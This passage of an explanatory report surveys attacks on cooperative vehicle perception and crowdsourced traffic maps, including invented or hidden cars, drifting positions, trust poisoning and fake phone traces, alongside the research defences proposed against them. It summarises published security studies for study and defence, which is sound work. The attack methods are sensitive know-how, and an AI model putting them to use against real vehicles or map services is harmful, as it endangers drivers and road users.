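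The researchers carried out the attacks afterwards by inserting false data into the recordings, then ran Baidu's Apollo driving software to see how it would respond. The collisions and hard stops in the paper therefore happened in software, and no car at Mcity crashed or braked because of false data.

In one scene, the victim is turning right at a green light. With early fusion, the attack made a non-existent vehicle appear to cross its path in 76% of frames, and Apollo stopped the car to give way. In another scene, the victim is pulling out of a parking place while a car approaches from behind. The attack hid the approaching car for the first 45 of 50 frames. The victim detected it too late, and Apollo reported a collision.

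Across all eight scenes, the attacks succeeded in 79–95% of frames, depending on the goal and the type of fusion. The results show that false data can change the decisions of serious driving software despite the imperfections of real sensors. They give little indication of how often this would happen in traffic, because the researchers chose the scenes for their danger and the recorded drivers could not react. The paper's defence, which compares the areas that different cars detect as empty or occupied, raised alarms an average of 1.5 seconds before the braking or collision.

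### From a small error to a wrong prediction

A change in what a car detects doesn't always change how it drives. Driving software tracks each object from frame to frame, predicts its movement and plans a path. It may ignore a false object that appears briefly or far away, but a small error near the car may matter a great deal if it persists.

Zhang, Zhang and Mao tested such small errors in their May 2026 study. Their attack shifts the apparent position of a real car near the victim by at most half a metre per frame in the driving scenarios, without adding or removing any vehicles. If the apparent position drifts towards the victim's lane, the tracking software may treat the drift as real movement, and the prediction software may then predict that the car will cut in. Earlier defences look for large contradictions, such as a car reported in an empty space, and the attack exploits this.

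The attacker again controls a participating car with a valid identity and knows the detection model. The most demanding version of the attack also requires knowing the victim's prediction software. A weaker version uses a different prediction program as a stand-in.

The researchers first replayed recordings of 102 simulated traffic scenes and 45 real ones. They measured how close the victim's software predicted the other car would come in the next two seconds. They classed a predicted gap of less than 3 metres as dangerous because it would trigger emergency braking in automated driving software.

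By this measure, the false data created danger in 19–50% of simulated scenes, depending on the detection model and the attacker's knowledge. The abstract gives only the top of this range, with the attack triggering behaviour such as unnecessary hard braking in up to 50% of scenarios. On the real-world recordings, the rate was 7–11%, or about three to five of 45 scenes.

One likely reason for the difference is that the real cars started farther apart. Without an attack, the average predicted gap was about 7 metres in the real scenes and about 4.6 metres in the simulated ones. The average effect of the attack was also small. For one model in simulation, the attack that used full knowledge of the prediction software narrowed the average gap from 4.6 to 4.4 metres, although the gap fell below 3 metres in a quarter of the scenes.

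Using different software in each car gave no protection in this study. An attack prepared on one type of network moved the target accurately in 87.5% of cases when the victim used another type, compared with 73.3% when both used the same type. The system translated both cars' features into a common format so that the cars could cooperate, and the false position remained after the translation. This is less reassuring than Tu and colleagues' finding that attacks work poorly on an unknown model.

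### Braking on a clear road

Replayed traffic can't show what the victim would do next, so the researchers also ran the attack in CARLA, a driving simulator where the victim's car responds to what it perceives. They tested two kinds of error.

In 12 runs, the false data made a car in the next lane appear to move into the victim's lane, and the victim braked unnecessarily in nine of them. The attack slowed the victim by 11.7 km/h on average, about half its speed, within a second. In the worst case, its speed dropped from at least 22 km/h to 6.5 km/h on an empty road.

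In another 10 runs, a stopped vehicle partly blocked the lane, and the false data made it appear out of the way. The victim braked late in four of these runs. Its time to collision (the time left before impact at its current speed) fell from 2.6 seconds to less than 1.5. In the worst run it was 0.1 seconds, which is too little time to stop. The paper illustrates a simulated collision.

These runs are the study's most direct evidence that a driving decision changed, but there were only 22, all at low risk to anyone. Only two vehicles shared data and one was the attacker, so there was no honest third car to contradict it. A third car might not have helped much, since one to three honest cars weakened the attack only slightly in separate tests on single frames. The study used open-source research software, and commercial systems may have undisclosed protections.

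### A defence that looks at one object at a time

Earlier defences caught at most about 13% of these attacks in the driving scenarios. Some of these defences compare whole feature maps, which have about 140,000 locations. The false data noticeably changes fewer than 0.04% of those locations, so its effect is too small to show up in the overall comparison.

The 2026 study's defence, PoseGuard, narrows the search in three steps. It first selects objects that could come close to the car's planned path. It then keeps only those where the pooled result disagrees with the car's own sensors. Finally, it compares the vehicles' features only in the area around each remaining object.

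With its threshold set to give false alarms in 5% of clean cases, PoseGuard detected 58–84% of the attacks in the simulated scenes and 49–53% in the real-world ones. It also detected the attack in all 22 CARLA runs. These are large improvements, but the defence still missed about half of the attacks on real-world data.

If a car checked one honestly reported object ten times a second, a 5% false alarm rate would mean a false alarm every two seconds on average, though the first two steps should make such checks less frequent. PoseGuard only raises an alarm, and the researchers leave the car's response to future work. Ignoring all outside data would stop the attack but bring back the blind spots that sharing is meant to remove.

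### What cars share on public roads in 2026

Vehicles on public roads already exchange messages, but most of these are simpler than the data in the experiments. Volkswagen has built more than two million cars for Europe with its Car2X radio system, according to Volkswagen's *A milestone for greater road safety*. The cars exchange warnings and locations within about 800 metres. Roadside equipment also takes part, including more than 1,000 roadworks trailers in Germany.

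The system mainly shows warnings to drivers, but an optional driving assistant can also slow the car for the end of a traffic queue that is not yet visible. A false warning could therefore slow a car today, but this would be a false hazard message, not an attack on pooled sensor data.

Two million cars is still a small share of Europe's traffic. Arockiasamy and Vinel (2026) note in *Performance Evaluation of V2X Communication Using Large-Scale Traffic Data* that only a small number of production vehicles broadcast even their own position and movement. In October 2026, Boban and colleagues found limited deployments in several markets but no massive rollout, and described the standard for sharing detected objects as recent. The United States has a national plan to equip a quarter of the junctions with traffic lights in its 75 largest metropolitan areas by 2028, according to Zhao and colleagues.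 In *C-V2X Technology Reaches U.S. Milestone with the First “Day One Deployment District”*, the industry association 5GAA says carmakers are moving from pilot projects towards production-ready designs.

Manufacturers are preparing for cars to share more data. The CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium's *Features* (2025), an industry specification, includes regular messages about the objects a car detects and makes received information available to automated driving systems. It requires a car to check that its own sensor results are plausible before sending them. That should catch many faults, but an attacker who controls the car can skip the check. For received messages, the specification only recommends that cars compare other vehicles' positions, speeds and similar data and report discrepancies to a central authority. The recommendation does not cover the detected objects listed in those messages.

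No attack on collaborative perception appears to be publicly known outside research. Zhang, Zhang and Mao compare their work only with other researchers' attacks, and say it remains unclear how practical such attacks are in real driving. So few cars share this kind of data that the lack of known incidents is weak evidence of safety. An incident might also be hard to recognise, since a car that brakes for a false report can look much like one that brakes because of an error in its own sensors.

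## Can vehicles identify a false source by comparing what they see?

Vehicles that compare observations can often tell that some of their pooled data is false, but they can less reliably tell which vehicle is responsible. If one car detects a van where another detects empty road, at least one is wrong. To decide which, a receiver needs more information, such as readings from sensors it already trusts, a record of each vehicle's past reports, or a third view of the same spot.

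### A shared map of empty space

Zhang, Jin and colleagues designed a defence called Collaborative Anomaly Detection (CAD) against their own attacks on pooled lidar data. It relies on the fact that a lidar scan shows where the road is empty as well as where objects are. CAD works in five steps:

1. Each car removes the ground and the background from its scan and groups the remaining points into objects. It then labels every part of the road as occupied, free or unknown. Unknown areas are those hidden behind something or more than about 50 metres away.
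2. Each car broadcasts this map, which takes up about 10 kilobytes, along with the motion of each object. The receiver uses the motion to shift all the maps to the same instant.
3. The receiver compares the maps. If an area is free on one map and occupied on another, it raises an alert.
4. The receiver merges the maps and treats contradicted areas as unknown, except where its own map covers them. There, its own map takes priority.
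5. The receiver compares the merged map with the objects that collaborative perception has detected. A car detected in free space may be an invention. An occupied area with no detected object may contain a real car that false data has hidden.

The whole process took 92 milliseconds on the kind of computer the researchers put in their cars, just under the 100 milliseconds between scans.

### Four cells of road

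Suppose a receiver shares data with an honest neighbour and a false source. The false source invents cars in cells 1, 2 and 4 and hides a van in cell 3.

| Cell | Actually there | Receiver's map | Honest neighbour's map | False source's map | Merged map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Free | Free | Occupied | Free |
| 2 | Nothing | Unknown | Free | Occupied | Unknown |
| 3 | Van | Unknown | Occupied | Free | Unknown |
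| 4 | Nothing | Unknown | Unknown | Occupied | Occupied |

In cell 1, the receiver's own sensors show that the road is empty, so it can identify the false source if those sensors are working correctly. In cells 2 and 3, it can tell that its neighbours' reports conflict, but not which neighbour is wrong. It can still treat both cells with caution.

The false source might instead send a truthful map of the first three cells alongside its false sensor data. The maps would then agree, but step 5 would expose the deception, because the receiver would detect a car in cell 2, which the maps mark as free, and no object in cell 3, which they mark as occupied.

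Neither check helps with cell 4, because only the false source claims to see it. Nothing contradicts the invented car, and the merged map even appears to support it. CAD's central condition is that at least one honest vehicle must see the disputed area.

In the simulated scenes, honest cars' maps covered 95.6% of the area within 30 metres of the receiver and 99.9% within 10 metres. On a road with few connected vehicles, a receiver would often have only its own map to compare against, and cells like the fourth would be common.

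### How much CAD caught

The paper's headline result is that CAD detected 91.5% of attacks with a false alarm rate of about 3%. Its results were lower for individual attacks on simulated scenes, where it raised an alert at the right place in 81–84% of scenarios, whether the cars shared raw points, neural features or finished boxes. In these tests the attacker also falsified its own map to avoid contradictions.

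The researchers also counted detection errors that no attacker had caused. By this measure, CAD caught 80–85% of false objects but only 38–43% of missed ones, mainly because many missed objects lay beyond the range of the maps. A receiver that used only its own map caught 7–14 percentage points fewer errors than one that also used its neighbours' maps.

Two of the Mcity scenes show what each kind of map contributes. In the right-turn scene, the invented car was in the victim's blind spot, but another honest car could see that the area was empty. In the parking scene, the victim's own lidar had picked up points from the hidden car, but the pooled detection overrode them. CAD gave a warning 2.1 seconds before the simulated collision.

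CAD is sensitive to timing. When the researchers delayed half of the scans by 100 milliseconds and switched off the correction for motion, it caught only 35% of false objects and 15% of missed ones. With the correction on, it caught 60% and 40%. CAD also has trouble with small road users, because a slight misalignment between maps can look like a contradiction. The false alarm rate rose to about 14% for pedestrians and 6% for cyclists.

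### From a disputed place to a suspect vehicle

CAD's alerts point to places, while other defences assess the vehicles themselves, so that a receiver can ignore a suspect vehicle's data or give it less weight. These defences differ in what they compare.

*Among Us* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2023) introduced ROBOSAC, in which the receiving vehicle first detects objects with its own sensors alone. It then repeats the detection with data from a random group of neighbours added, and compares the two lists of objects. If the lists are similar enough, it accepts the group. Otherwise it tries another group, up to a set number of draws, and relies on its own sensors if none passes.

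Suppose a share η of the neighbours is malicious and each group has s members. ROBOSAC calculates the chance p that at least one of N groups contains no attacker as

p = 1 − [1 − (1 − η)^s]^N

With one attacker among five neighbours and groups of three, seven draws give at least a 99% chance of picking at least one group without the attacker. Li and colleagues tested this setting on a junction from V2X-Sim, a simulated dataset. Average precision was 39.7 under attack with no defence, 63.5 when the receiver used only its own sensors, and 77.3 with ROBOSAC. With three partners known to be honest, it would have been 78.0.

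The formula overestimates the chance of success in small fleets because it treats the members of a group as if they were chosen independently. If the receiver picks four partners from five neighbours, only one of the five possible groups leaves out the attacker. Nine draws, the number the formula gives for a 99% chance of success, then succeed about 87% of the time. Li and colleagues measured 89%.

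Each draw also requires running the detection network again, which took 27 milliseconds on their hardware. Seven draws fit between scans in a dataset with five scans a second, but only about three would fit at ten a second.

*CP-uniGuard* (2025) criticises ROBOSAC for requiring the share of attackers in advance, which a car on the road usually doesn't know. *Among Us* partly answers this with a procedure that starts by trusting every neighbour and tries smaller groups until one passes. The procedure estimated the share to within 0.02 on average, but needed 8 draws in total when a fifth of the neighbours were malicious and 59 when four fifths were. It also assumes that the share stays fixed, although a moving car's neighbours keep changing.

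In *MADE*, Zhao, Xiang and colleagues (2023) test each neighbour separately, using two measures. The match loss compares detected objects with the receiver's own detections. The collaborative reconstruction loss compares neural features, using a network trained on honest data to rebuild them. A large rebuilding error suggests something is abnormal. A statistical procedure limits the expected share of honest vehicles among those the method flags. The team evaluated MADE on V2X-Sim and DAIR-V2X, a dataset recorded on real roads.

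Hallyburton and Pajic's *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (2025) adds memory by carrying trust scores forward from one step to the next. Their method, MATE, keeps a score for each vehicle, which sets how much weight its reports receive, and a similar score for each tracked object. At every step, it updates the previous scores with new evidence by Bayes' rule. A vehicle's trust rises when it reports an object that the fleet is tracking and falls when it fails to report one that it should be able to see. A single lapse has little effect, but repeated lapses add up.

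LUCIA, also from 2025, applies trust inside the fusion network. *GLST* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that LUCIA measures how far each vehicle's neural features are from those of the other vehicles. The greater the distance, the less attention the network gives to that vehicle's data. The receiver can therefore reduce a suspect vehicle's influence gradually instead of accepting or rejecting its data outright.

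### One lie among many true reports

An attacker can lie about one object and report all the others correctly. Several of these defences then miss the lie because they average over all the objects. ROBOSAC compares whole scenes, so two lists that match on 20 cars and differ on one are still 95% alike. The threshold for agreement can't be very strict either, because neighbours are useful only if they add objects that the receiver missed.

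Averaging over time doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a car reports on 20 objects in each of ten frames and lies about the same one every time. A simple trust score, starting from one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, would be

(1 + 190) / (2 + 200) ≈ 95%

If the receiver kept a separate score for the disputed object, the car would have ten failures and no successes, which gives a score of 1/12, or about 8%. Waiting longer would not lower the combined score, because true reports accumulate faster than false ones.

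*Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence called SABER, which builds on this idea. SABER counts each vehicle's repeated omissions and unsupported reports for each object. When a count exceeds a limit, SABER gives that vehicle-object pair its own trust score and caps the vehicle's overall trust at its lowest pair score. It also excludes a vehicle's own reports when estimating whether the disputed object exists, so an attacker can't corroborate itself.

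The team compared SABER with three of the earlier defences on OPV2V, a simulated dataset, in 688 cases with three to five cars. Each case had ten honest frames followed by ten with false data. The table shows how often each defence flagged the attacker and how often it flagged honest cars when the cars shared neural features and the attacker targeted one object.

| Defence | Invented car: attacker flagged | Invented car: honest cars flagged | Hidden car: attacker flagged | Hidden car: honest cars flagged |
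|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROBOSAC | 1.9% | 1.9% | 3.9% | 3.5% |
| LUCIA | 27.1% | 27.4% | 30.0% | 27.7% |
| MATE | 34.3% | 20.7% | 94.7% | 26.0% |
| SABER | 87.6% | 1.4% | 85.9% | 1.3% |

ROBOSAC and LUCIA flagged attackers hardly more often than they flagged honest cars, so their flags were almost useless for identifying attackers here. MATE found most attackers that hid a car, but it also flagged about a quarter of the honest vehicles. It did worse with invented cars because the attacker's own reports made those cars seem more real.

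These figures come from SABER's designers and depend on the type of attack. LUCIA detected attackers better than SABER when the attack disturbed the whole feature map, flagging 90.9% of attackers and 3.3% of honest cars. Subtler attacks may go undetected. When Zhang, Zhang and Mao slightly shifted a real car's apparent position, ROBOSAC and MATE each detected at most 5% of cases.

Like CAD, SABER cannot detect an attack if no honest vehicle sees the disputed object, because nothing contradicts the attacker. If only one honest vehicle sees it, and that vehicle and the attacker have similar records, SABER may be unable to tell which report is false. It can also miss an attack that ends after one or two frames.

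### Several false sources

False sources can make one another look trustworthy even if they don't coordinate. LUCIA rates a vehicle's trustworthiness by the average distance between its features and those of the other vehicles. If several attackers send similar false features, each lowers the others' average distance and so raises their trust. He et al. call this a pseudo-consensus.

Their defence, GLST, published in July 2026, combines three comparisons. The first resembles LUCIA's comparison of whole feature maps. The second focuses on areas where the receiver's own detections are uncertain but its sensors respond strongly. The third compares the spatial pattern in those areas with the pattern in the receiver's own features. Attackers can't shift this reference by agreeing with each other.

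The researchers tested it on OPV2V with a stealthy attack that imitates honest features. Without an attack, average precision was 91. With attackers, it fell to the following scores:

| Attackers | No defence | ROBOSAC | LUCIA | GLST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 | 49 | 85 | 82 |
| 2 | 22 | 75 | 25 | 79 |
| 3 | 17 | 66 | 13 | 67 |
| 4 | 9 | 50 | 11 | 67 |

LUCIA was the best defence against one attacker but gave almost no protection against two. In the two-attacker test, its trust scores averaged 0.68 for honest vehicles and 0.62 for attackers, too close for the network to give more weight to the honest data. GLST's scores averaged 0.32 for honest vehicles and 0.02 for attackers.

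No scene in OPV2V has more than seven connected vehicles, so four attackers in a scene are always a majority. GLST can cope with this partly because it always trusts the receiver's own data. Without trusted data like this, honest sources can outvote fewer false ones.

### No trusted vehicle

The receiver's own data may also be false if someone has interfered with its lidar. *All Vehicles Can Lie* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses recent scans as the reference. Its method, PRBI, relies on traffic changing little between scans. In the paper's tests, the lists of objects detected in successive scans were about 80% alike under normal conditions and rarely more than 30% alike under attack.

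If a frame differs too much from the last accepted one, PRBI splits the vehicles into two groups, detects objects with each group's data, and compares both results with the accepted frame. Every member of a group that passes receives a credit. Any group that includes an attacker fails, so the attacker never earns credits while honest vehicles accumulate them.

PRBI also uses the share of possible credits awarded to estimate the number of attackers. With k attackers, a randomly chosen group has about a 1/2^k chance of containing none of them. If a quarter of the possible credits have been awarded, PRBI estimates two attackers, because log₂ 4 = 2.

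Yu and colleagues tested PRBI on V2X-Sim with five vehicles. It needed an average of 2.5 checks per frame, compared with 7.1 for ROBOSAC. With two attackers, it recovered 79–87% of the lost precision, depending on the attack. For one common attack, the precision score fell from 81 to 17 and PRBI restored it to 69, while a car using only its own sensors scored 56. PRBI identified every attacker, but when there were two, it also mistook 6% of honest vehicles for attackers.

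PRBI's estimate takes much longer to settle in larger groups. It took about 100 frames with 15 vehicles and up to 500 with 20, or about 20 seconds and up to 100 seconds at the dataset's five scans a second. That is longer than many cars stay near each other.

Checks that require "no trusted vehicle" still depend on at least one vehicle being honest and on the receiver's computer running them correctly. PRBI also assumes that the first frame is right. Because PRBI looks for abrupt changes across the scene, it would probably miss a single car whose reported position drifts slightly from its true one.

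STTrust, a defence from November 2026, combines consistency over time with each vehicle's history. *Zero-Query Transferable Pretend Benign Attacks with Amortized Online Generation for Cooperative Perception* (2026) reports that STTrust improved recovery from attacks on two simulated datasets, OPV2V and V2XSet, and on V2V4Real, which was recorded from real vehicles.

### Is the vehicle that disagrees at fault?

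Defences that score vehicles by agreement treat a vehicle that contradicts the others as a likely false source. But vehicles that report accurately can also disagree, because they see the same object from different sides. An object whose shape is clear from the side may return few laser points to a car directly behind it.

In May 2026, five months before presenting SABER, the same team showed that an attacker could exploit this. In *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) arranged scenes so that one honest vehicle would perceive a spot differently from its honest neighbours. The attacker didn't have to break into a vehicle or send a false message. The defence detected a real disagreement and blamed the vehicle in the minority.

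The table gives each defence's strongest result on OPV2V. MATE's percentages are for ten-frame sequences, and the others are for single frames. CAD's figure counts alerts at the disputed spot, since CAD does not itself score vehicles.

| Defence | Penalised in normal traffic | Penalised after staged disagreement | Average precision lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATE | 12.9% | 87.8% | 4.2 points |
| MADE | 9.9% | 52.1% | 5.8 points |
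| CAD | Not given | 50.8% | Not given |
| LUCIA | 36.6% | 57.5% | None |

The study reports that defences penalised the targeted honest vehicle in up to 87.76% of scenarios and that average precision fell by up to 6.0 points, but these maxima come from different tests. The 6.0-point loss occurred when LUCIA was used with another fusion network. In that test, LUCIA penalised the vehicle in 32.9% of frames, compared with 31.7% in normal traffic. Most of the loss therefore probably came from the staged scene confusing the detector directly, and little from reduced trust in the vehicle. The MADE results are clearer evidence that misplaced blame does harm, because both the penalties and the loss of precision were large.

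For comparison, excluding the targeted vehicle from every frame of an ordinary scene caused a loss of 4.8 to 10.6 points, depending on how much that vehicle saw that the others couldn't. When the researchers selected scenes that favoured the attack, the maximum loss rose to 13 points.

The effect also appeared when they inserted the disagreement into V2X-Real, a set of recordings from real roads. MATE's penalty rate rose from 27.8% to 55.2%, and MADE's from 9.3% to 44.4%. The 27.8% rate is a concern in itself, because it means ordinary sensor noise led MATE to penalise an honest vehicle in more than a quarter of sequences with no attacker present.

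ROBOSAC was hardly affected because it compares whole scenes, and a disagreement about one object barely changes the result. For the same reason, it missed nearly all the false reports about single objects in the SABER tests. Liu and colleagues describe this as a dilemma, because a defence sensitive enough to detect one false object is usually sensitive enough to penalise one honest disagreement.

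SABER tries to separate honest errors from deliberate ones by distance and duration. In the team's measurements, most honest errors were brief and concerned objects more than 50 metres away, so SABER concentrates on persistent contradictions about nearby objects. However, an attacker can stage a persistent disagreement about a nearby object, so this screening seems unlikely to protect an honest vehicle from such an attack.

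### Masking disputed areas

The team counters its own attack with a method called TrustReflect, which leaves uncertain areas out of the trust calculation. Each vehicle applies the defence's test to its own data and creates a mask marking any area that looks doubtful. It sends this mask with its other data, and receivers ignore the marked area when they update the sender's trust score. The method needs one extra field in the message and no retraining.

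Masking reduced the attack's success rate by 35–100%, depending on the defence and the scene. In the strongest attacks on OPV2V, masking cut the share of cases in which MATE penalised the targeted vehicle from 87.8% to 28.6%, and cut MADE's share from 52.1% to 9.2%. CAD's alert rate at the disputed spot fell from 50.8% to 0.5%. MATE's 28.6% was still about three times its rate in normal traffic with masking (9.5%).

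Precision recovered less than trust did. With MADE, masking restored 1.7 of the 5.8 points of precision lost, which again suggests that much of the damage came directly from the confusing scene.

TrustReflect also depends on vehicles being honest about their doubts. A malicious vehicle could falsify its data for an area and mark that area as uncertain. Receivers would then leave its data for that area out of the pooled picture, which limits the harm, but the vehicle's trust score would not fall. Liu and colleagues excluded such behaviour from their tests and consider it an open problem to distinguish honest from malicious uncertainty.

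## How have crowdsourced traffic maps come to show false conditions, and what prevents it?

Researchers and an artist have made crowdsourced traffic maps show nonexistent jams by sending them misleading phone positions. The maps have also shown open motorways as closed, for reasons nobody has fully explained in public. These false closures did far more harm than the fake jams. Published defences could make it harder to fool a map with fake vehicles, but would do little about a wrong closure in the map's own data.

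A car that pools lidar scans can compare a neighbour's report with its own view of the road, but a traffic map has no view of its own. Most of its contributors supply only a phone's position and an occasional tap on the screen, unlike the Waymo robotaxis that report potholes to Waze.

### From phones to routes

A phone sends Google Maps or Waze a series of positions, called a trace, which shows how fast the phone is moving along a road. The software combines the traces from each stretch of road and marks a jam if the resulting speed is low for that kind of road.

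The combined speed need not be a plain average. Wang, Wang and colleagues, in *Ghost Riders*, a study of Waze published in versions from 2015 to 2018, inferred from experiments that Waze gave extra weight to the larger group of vehicles. Suppose three cars pass at 30 mph while a fourth looks for parking at 10 mph. The plain average is 25 mph, but the rule they inferred gives

(30 × 3 + 25 × 1) / 4 = 28.75 mph.

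This stops one slow driver from making a busy street look jammed on the map. It also lets whoever controls most of the phones on a road largely determine the speed the map shows there.

Users' reports of accidents and hazards go through a separate process. Waze merges reports of the same type at the same place, and in the *Ghost Riders* tests it deleted a report after two "not there" responses in a row. Google Maps asks other users to confirm a hazard and normally removes it if nobody does, according to *Google Maps is flooded with incident reports that won't go away* (McNeal, 2026).

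Road closures shown on Google Maps can come from several sources. A Google spokesperson quoted in Engadget's *Google Maps falsely told drivers in Germany* (2025) said the map's data comes from third-party providers, public sources and users.

The app then recommends the route with the shortest estimated time. Suppose the usual route takes 10 minutes and a detour takes 14. A false jam that adds three minutes doesn't change the recommendation, but one that adds five diverts every driver who follows the app. A false closure removes the road from the options, so it diverts drivers even if the only detour takes an hour.

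Diverted drivers also stop sending data from the road they avoid. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a false jam lasted 25 to 30 minutes if no other cars drove by. Once the combined speed returned to normal, the jam disappeared within two to five minutes.

### A false jam on a campus

In 2014 Shir Yadid and Meital Ben Sinai, two students at the Technion in Haifa, Israel, made Waze show a traffic jam that did not exist. They used software that imitated phones and sent false positions. Atherton writes in *Israeli Students Spoof Waze App With Fake Traffic Jam* that they registered thousands of fake users, which then reported being stuck in traffic.

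Ben Sinai, Partush and colleagues give a lower number in their own account, *Exploiting Social Navigation*, a paper for the 2015 Black Hat Asia security conference. They say that 15 simulated drivers reporting false positions were enough to change Waze's estimate of the traffic. They also found that reporting a jam by hand only put a notice on the map and did not affect routes.

The map showed traffic moving at 8 km/h, and the jam stayed on the map for about 20 minutes after the simulated drivers stopped. Waze changed its recommended route across the campus from a 1.5 km route taking three minutes to a 1.6 km route taking four. This detour would have added one minute to a driver's trip, though the paper calls the influence on routing dramatic.

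The team avoided major roads and chose the campus because it was small and fairly closed off. This reduced the risk to real Waze users but did not remove it, since some drove there. The researchers did not try to create false road closures, because they considered the danger to real drivers too great.

At that time, Waze registered accounts without checking that a real driver or phone was behind them. Accounts gained influence through use, and simulated drivers could gain it the same way. A good record therefore did not prove that a driver existed, which is a problem for any map that relies on trust scores.

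The students' advisers told Waze how the attack worked. Ben Sinai and colleagues recommend that Waze use data from mobile phone networks. It could require a working phone number and occasionally check that a phone's reported position was near the mast it was using. An attacker would then need many SIM cards and a lot of equipment close to the target. However, the networks might charge for these checks.

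### A thousand cars on an empty highway

Wang and colleagues ran 1,000 simulated vehicles, which they called ghost riders, on a single server and sent them along a secluded highway in Texas. A jam appeared on Waze after five minutes and stayed there for the rest of the hour-long test.

One simulated vehicle was always enough to create a jam on roads with no real Waze users nearby. The team found the same result on 18 roads in five US states and British Columbia. In another test, three simulated vehicles kept a jam on the map for 50 minutes even though two others, standing in for honest drivers, kept passing at high speed. This is consistent with a rule that favours the majority.

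When a false jam made the current route slower than a detour, Waze automatically moved the test user to the detour.

False jams on Waze did not appear on Google Maps, but Google Maps copied false accidents, roadworks and objects on the road within about two minutes, without verifying them. A driver who checked both apps would have found that they agreed, but only because both showed the same invented report. This is the same double counting as in the Mill Road example.

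The researchers took more care than the Technion team to avoid real drivers. They got approval from an ethics board, chose roads with almost no traffic, and worked mostly between 2 and 5 a.m. They constantly scanned the area for other Waze users and stopped if anyone came near, which happened in two tests.

Waze's response dealt mainly with another problem in the same study, that ghost riders could follow real users because the app showed nearby drivers' positions. The researchers tried to alert Waze before their first write-up in November 2014. By October 2015 the app sent positions only while the user was driving, and it hid where trips began and ended.

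In April 2016 the news outlet Fusion covered the study, and Waze responded the next day. It switched off social features in older versions of the app and encoded the app's messages to its servers, but the researchers decoded them within a day. Waze began working with the team in May 2016 and later removed the identifiers that had made it easy to track a person over many trips. It also required verification by text message before showing users any identifying details of nearby drivers, though the researchers got past this check.

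These changes made tracking much harder, but none of them verified that a phone was at the location it reported, so the weakness that allowed false jams remained.

### Ninety-nine phones in a cart

In February 2020 the German artist Simon Weckert showed that phones reporting their true positions can create a false traffic jam on Google Maps. He pulled a handcart containing 99 smartphones through Berlin, and the map marked the streets red. The Japan Media Arts Festival's *24th Art Division Social Impact Award* describes the phones as second-hand, while Digital Trends says Weckert borrowed and rented them.

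Digital Trends also reports that Google Maps sent drivers to other streets. The effect was probably small because the jam appeared only when the street was otherwise empty. In an interview quoted by Android Authority, Weckert said that the map showed normal traffic again if one vehicle passed the cart at normal speed.

On Google Maps, then, one normal car could outweigh 99 slow phones, whereas Wang and colleagues inferred that Waze uses a majority rule. Evidence about how one map combines traces may therefore not apply to another.

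Google responded with a joke about cars, carts and camels, and said it loved seeing creative uses of its map. It had not contacted Weckert directly by the time he spoke to Android Authority.

The map was wrong because it treated the slow phones in the cart as slow cars. All 99 phones were real, had their own SIM cards and reported their true positions, so the network checks that Ben Sinai and colleagues recommended would have accepted every one.

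### Open roads that looked closed

The most disruptive errors on traffic maps have not been traced to an attacker. On 29 May 2025, Google Maps wrongly showed motorways across much of Germany, and roads in parts of Belgium and the Netherlands, as closed. Thubron (2025), in *German roads thrown into chaos after Google Maps mislabels highways as closed*, reports that the error lasted around two hours. It came at the start of a four-day holiday break, and drivers who left the motorways caused long jams on smaller roads. Some people feared a terrorist attack or a hack by a foreign state, and some reported the closures to the police, according to GovTech.

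Google first declined to comment on the case and described its data sources in general terms. It later told the technology site Ars Technica that it had investigated a "technical issue" that temporarily showed inaccurate closures, and had removed them. This suggests a fault, but Google did not explain which source or program had failed. Earlier that month, the app had also shown open motorway tunnels in part of Germany as closed.

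In a smaller but much longer-lasting error, Google Maps showed the southbound A3 as closed between Niedernhausen and the Wiesbaden interchange for more than half a day on 10 March 2026. Many drivers left the motorway and looked for a way through Wiesbaden, where the extra traffic was worst in the rush hour. In the City of Wiesbaden's *False Report Circulated for Hours*, Andreas Kowol, the head of the city's transport department, said such errors must be corrected within minutes. The city gave no cause for the false closure, and Google does not appear to have explained it publicly.

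In September 2026, Google Maps wrongly showed the A9, a major road in Scotland, as closed and sent drivers along a single-lane road through villages in Perthshire. Some drivers had to reverse to get out of the congestion, according to deCourville (2026), in *Google Maps Glitch Wreaks Havoc In Scotland*. The disruption affected three villages for a weekend, and some residents could not leave their homes, according to Loupia (2026), in *À cause d'un bug, Google Maps envoie de nombreux automobilistes*. Google said it had fixed the problem, but users were still reporting trouble days later.

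The Italian news agency 9colonne describes a similar case on the Brenner motorway. Google Maps directed drivers between Bolzano and Trento to leave the motorway although it was open. Roadworks had narrowed the carriageway, so a notice about the works may have been misrecorded as a closure before it reached the map, but nobody has established this.

Drivers who ignored a false closure could in principle have helped to correct it. If their phones were sharing positions with Google, the company was receiving traces of vehicles moving normally along a motorway that its map showed as closed. A few such traces might come from emergency vehicles or road crews, but hundreds would be strong evidence that the road was open. Google has not said whether its software checked the closures against these traces in any of these cases.

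A report can also become false by staying on the map too long. In October 2026 McNeal found that incident reports on Google Maps were staying up for hours or even days around Chicago, Indianapolis, Minneapolis and other cities in the American Midwest. The reports may well have been true when filed, but the expiry process, which is supposed to remove old reports even if nobody disputes them, seems to have failed.

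### What Waze and Google say they do now

Waze's reliability ratings and reporting limits work best when most accounts belong to separate, real drivers. They offer less protection if one person controls both the account that files a report and the accounts that confirm it.

Google relies on the confirmations and expiry that McNeal describes, and on corrections from users. But it accepts reports of wrong directions only from a computer, and only in some countries, so a driver stuck in a Perthshire village could not have sent one from a phone.

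Both companies also take closure data from road authorities. In July 2026 the mapping-software company Esri extended a service that lets local authorities send closures to Google Maps and Waze from one database. More than 100 communities already contribute, according to Mitchell in *Esri Opens Community Maps Road Closure Sharing to Google Maps And Waze*.

An official source should reduce false closures, since a road authority usually knows which roads it has closed. But if the authority makes a mistake, Google Maps and Waze may both show it. During the German incident of May 2025, drivers could discover the error on Google Maps by checking Waze or Apple Maps, which showed the roads as open. Comparing Google Maps with Waze is less useful when both got the closure from the same database.

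Neither company appears to publish how it detects fake vehicles. This secrecy is reasonable because the details would help an attacker, but it means outsiders cannot tell whether the false jams of 2014 to 2020 would still work. The published experiments are too old to settle the question.

### Phones that have met

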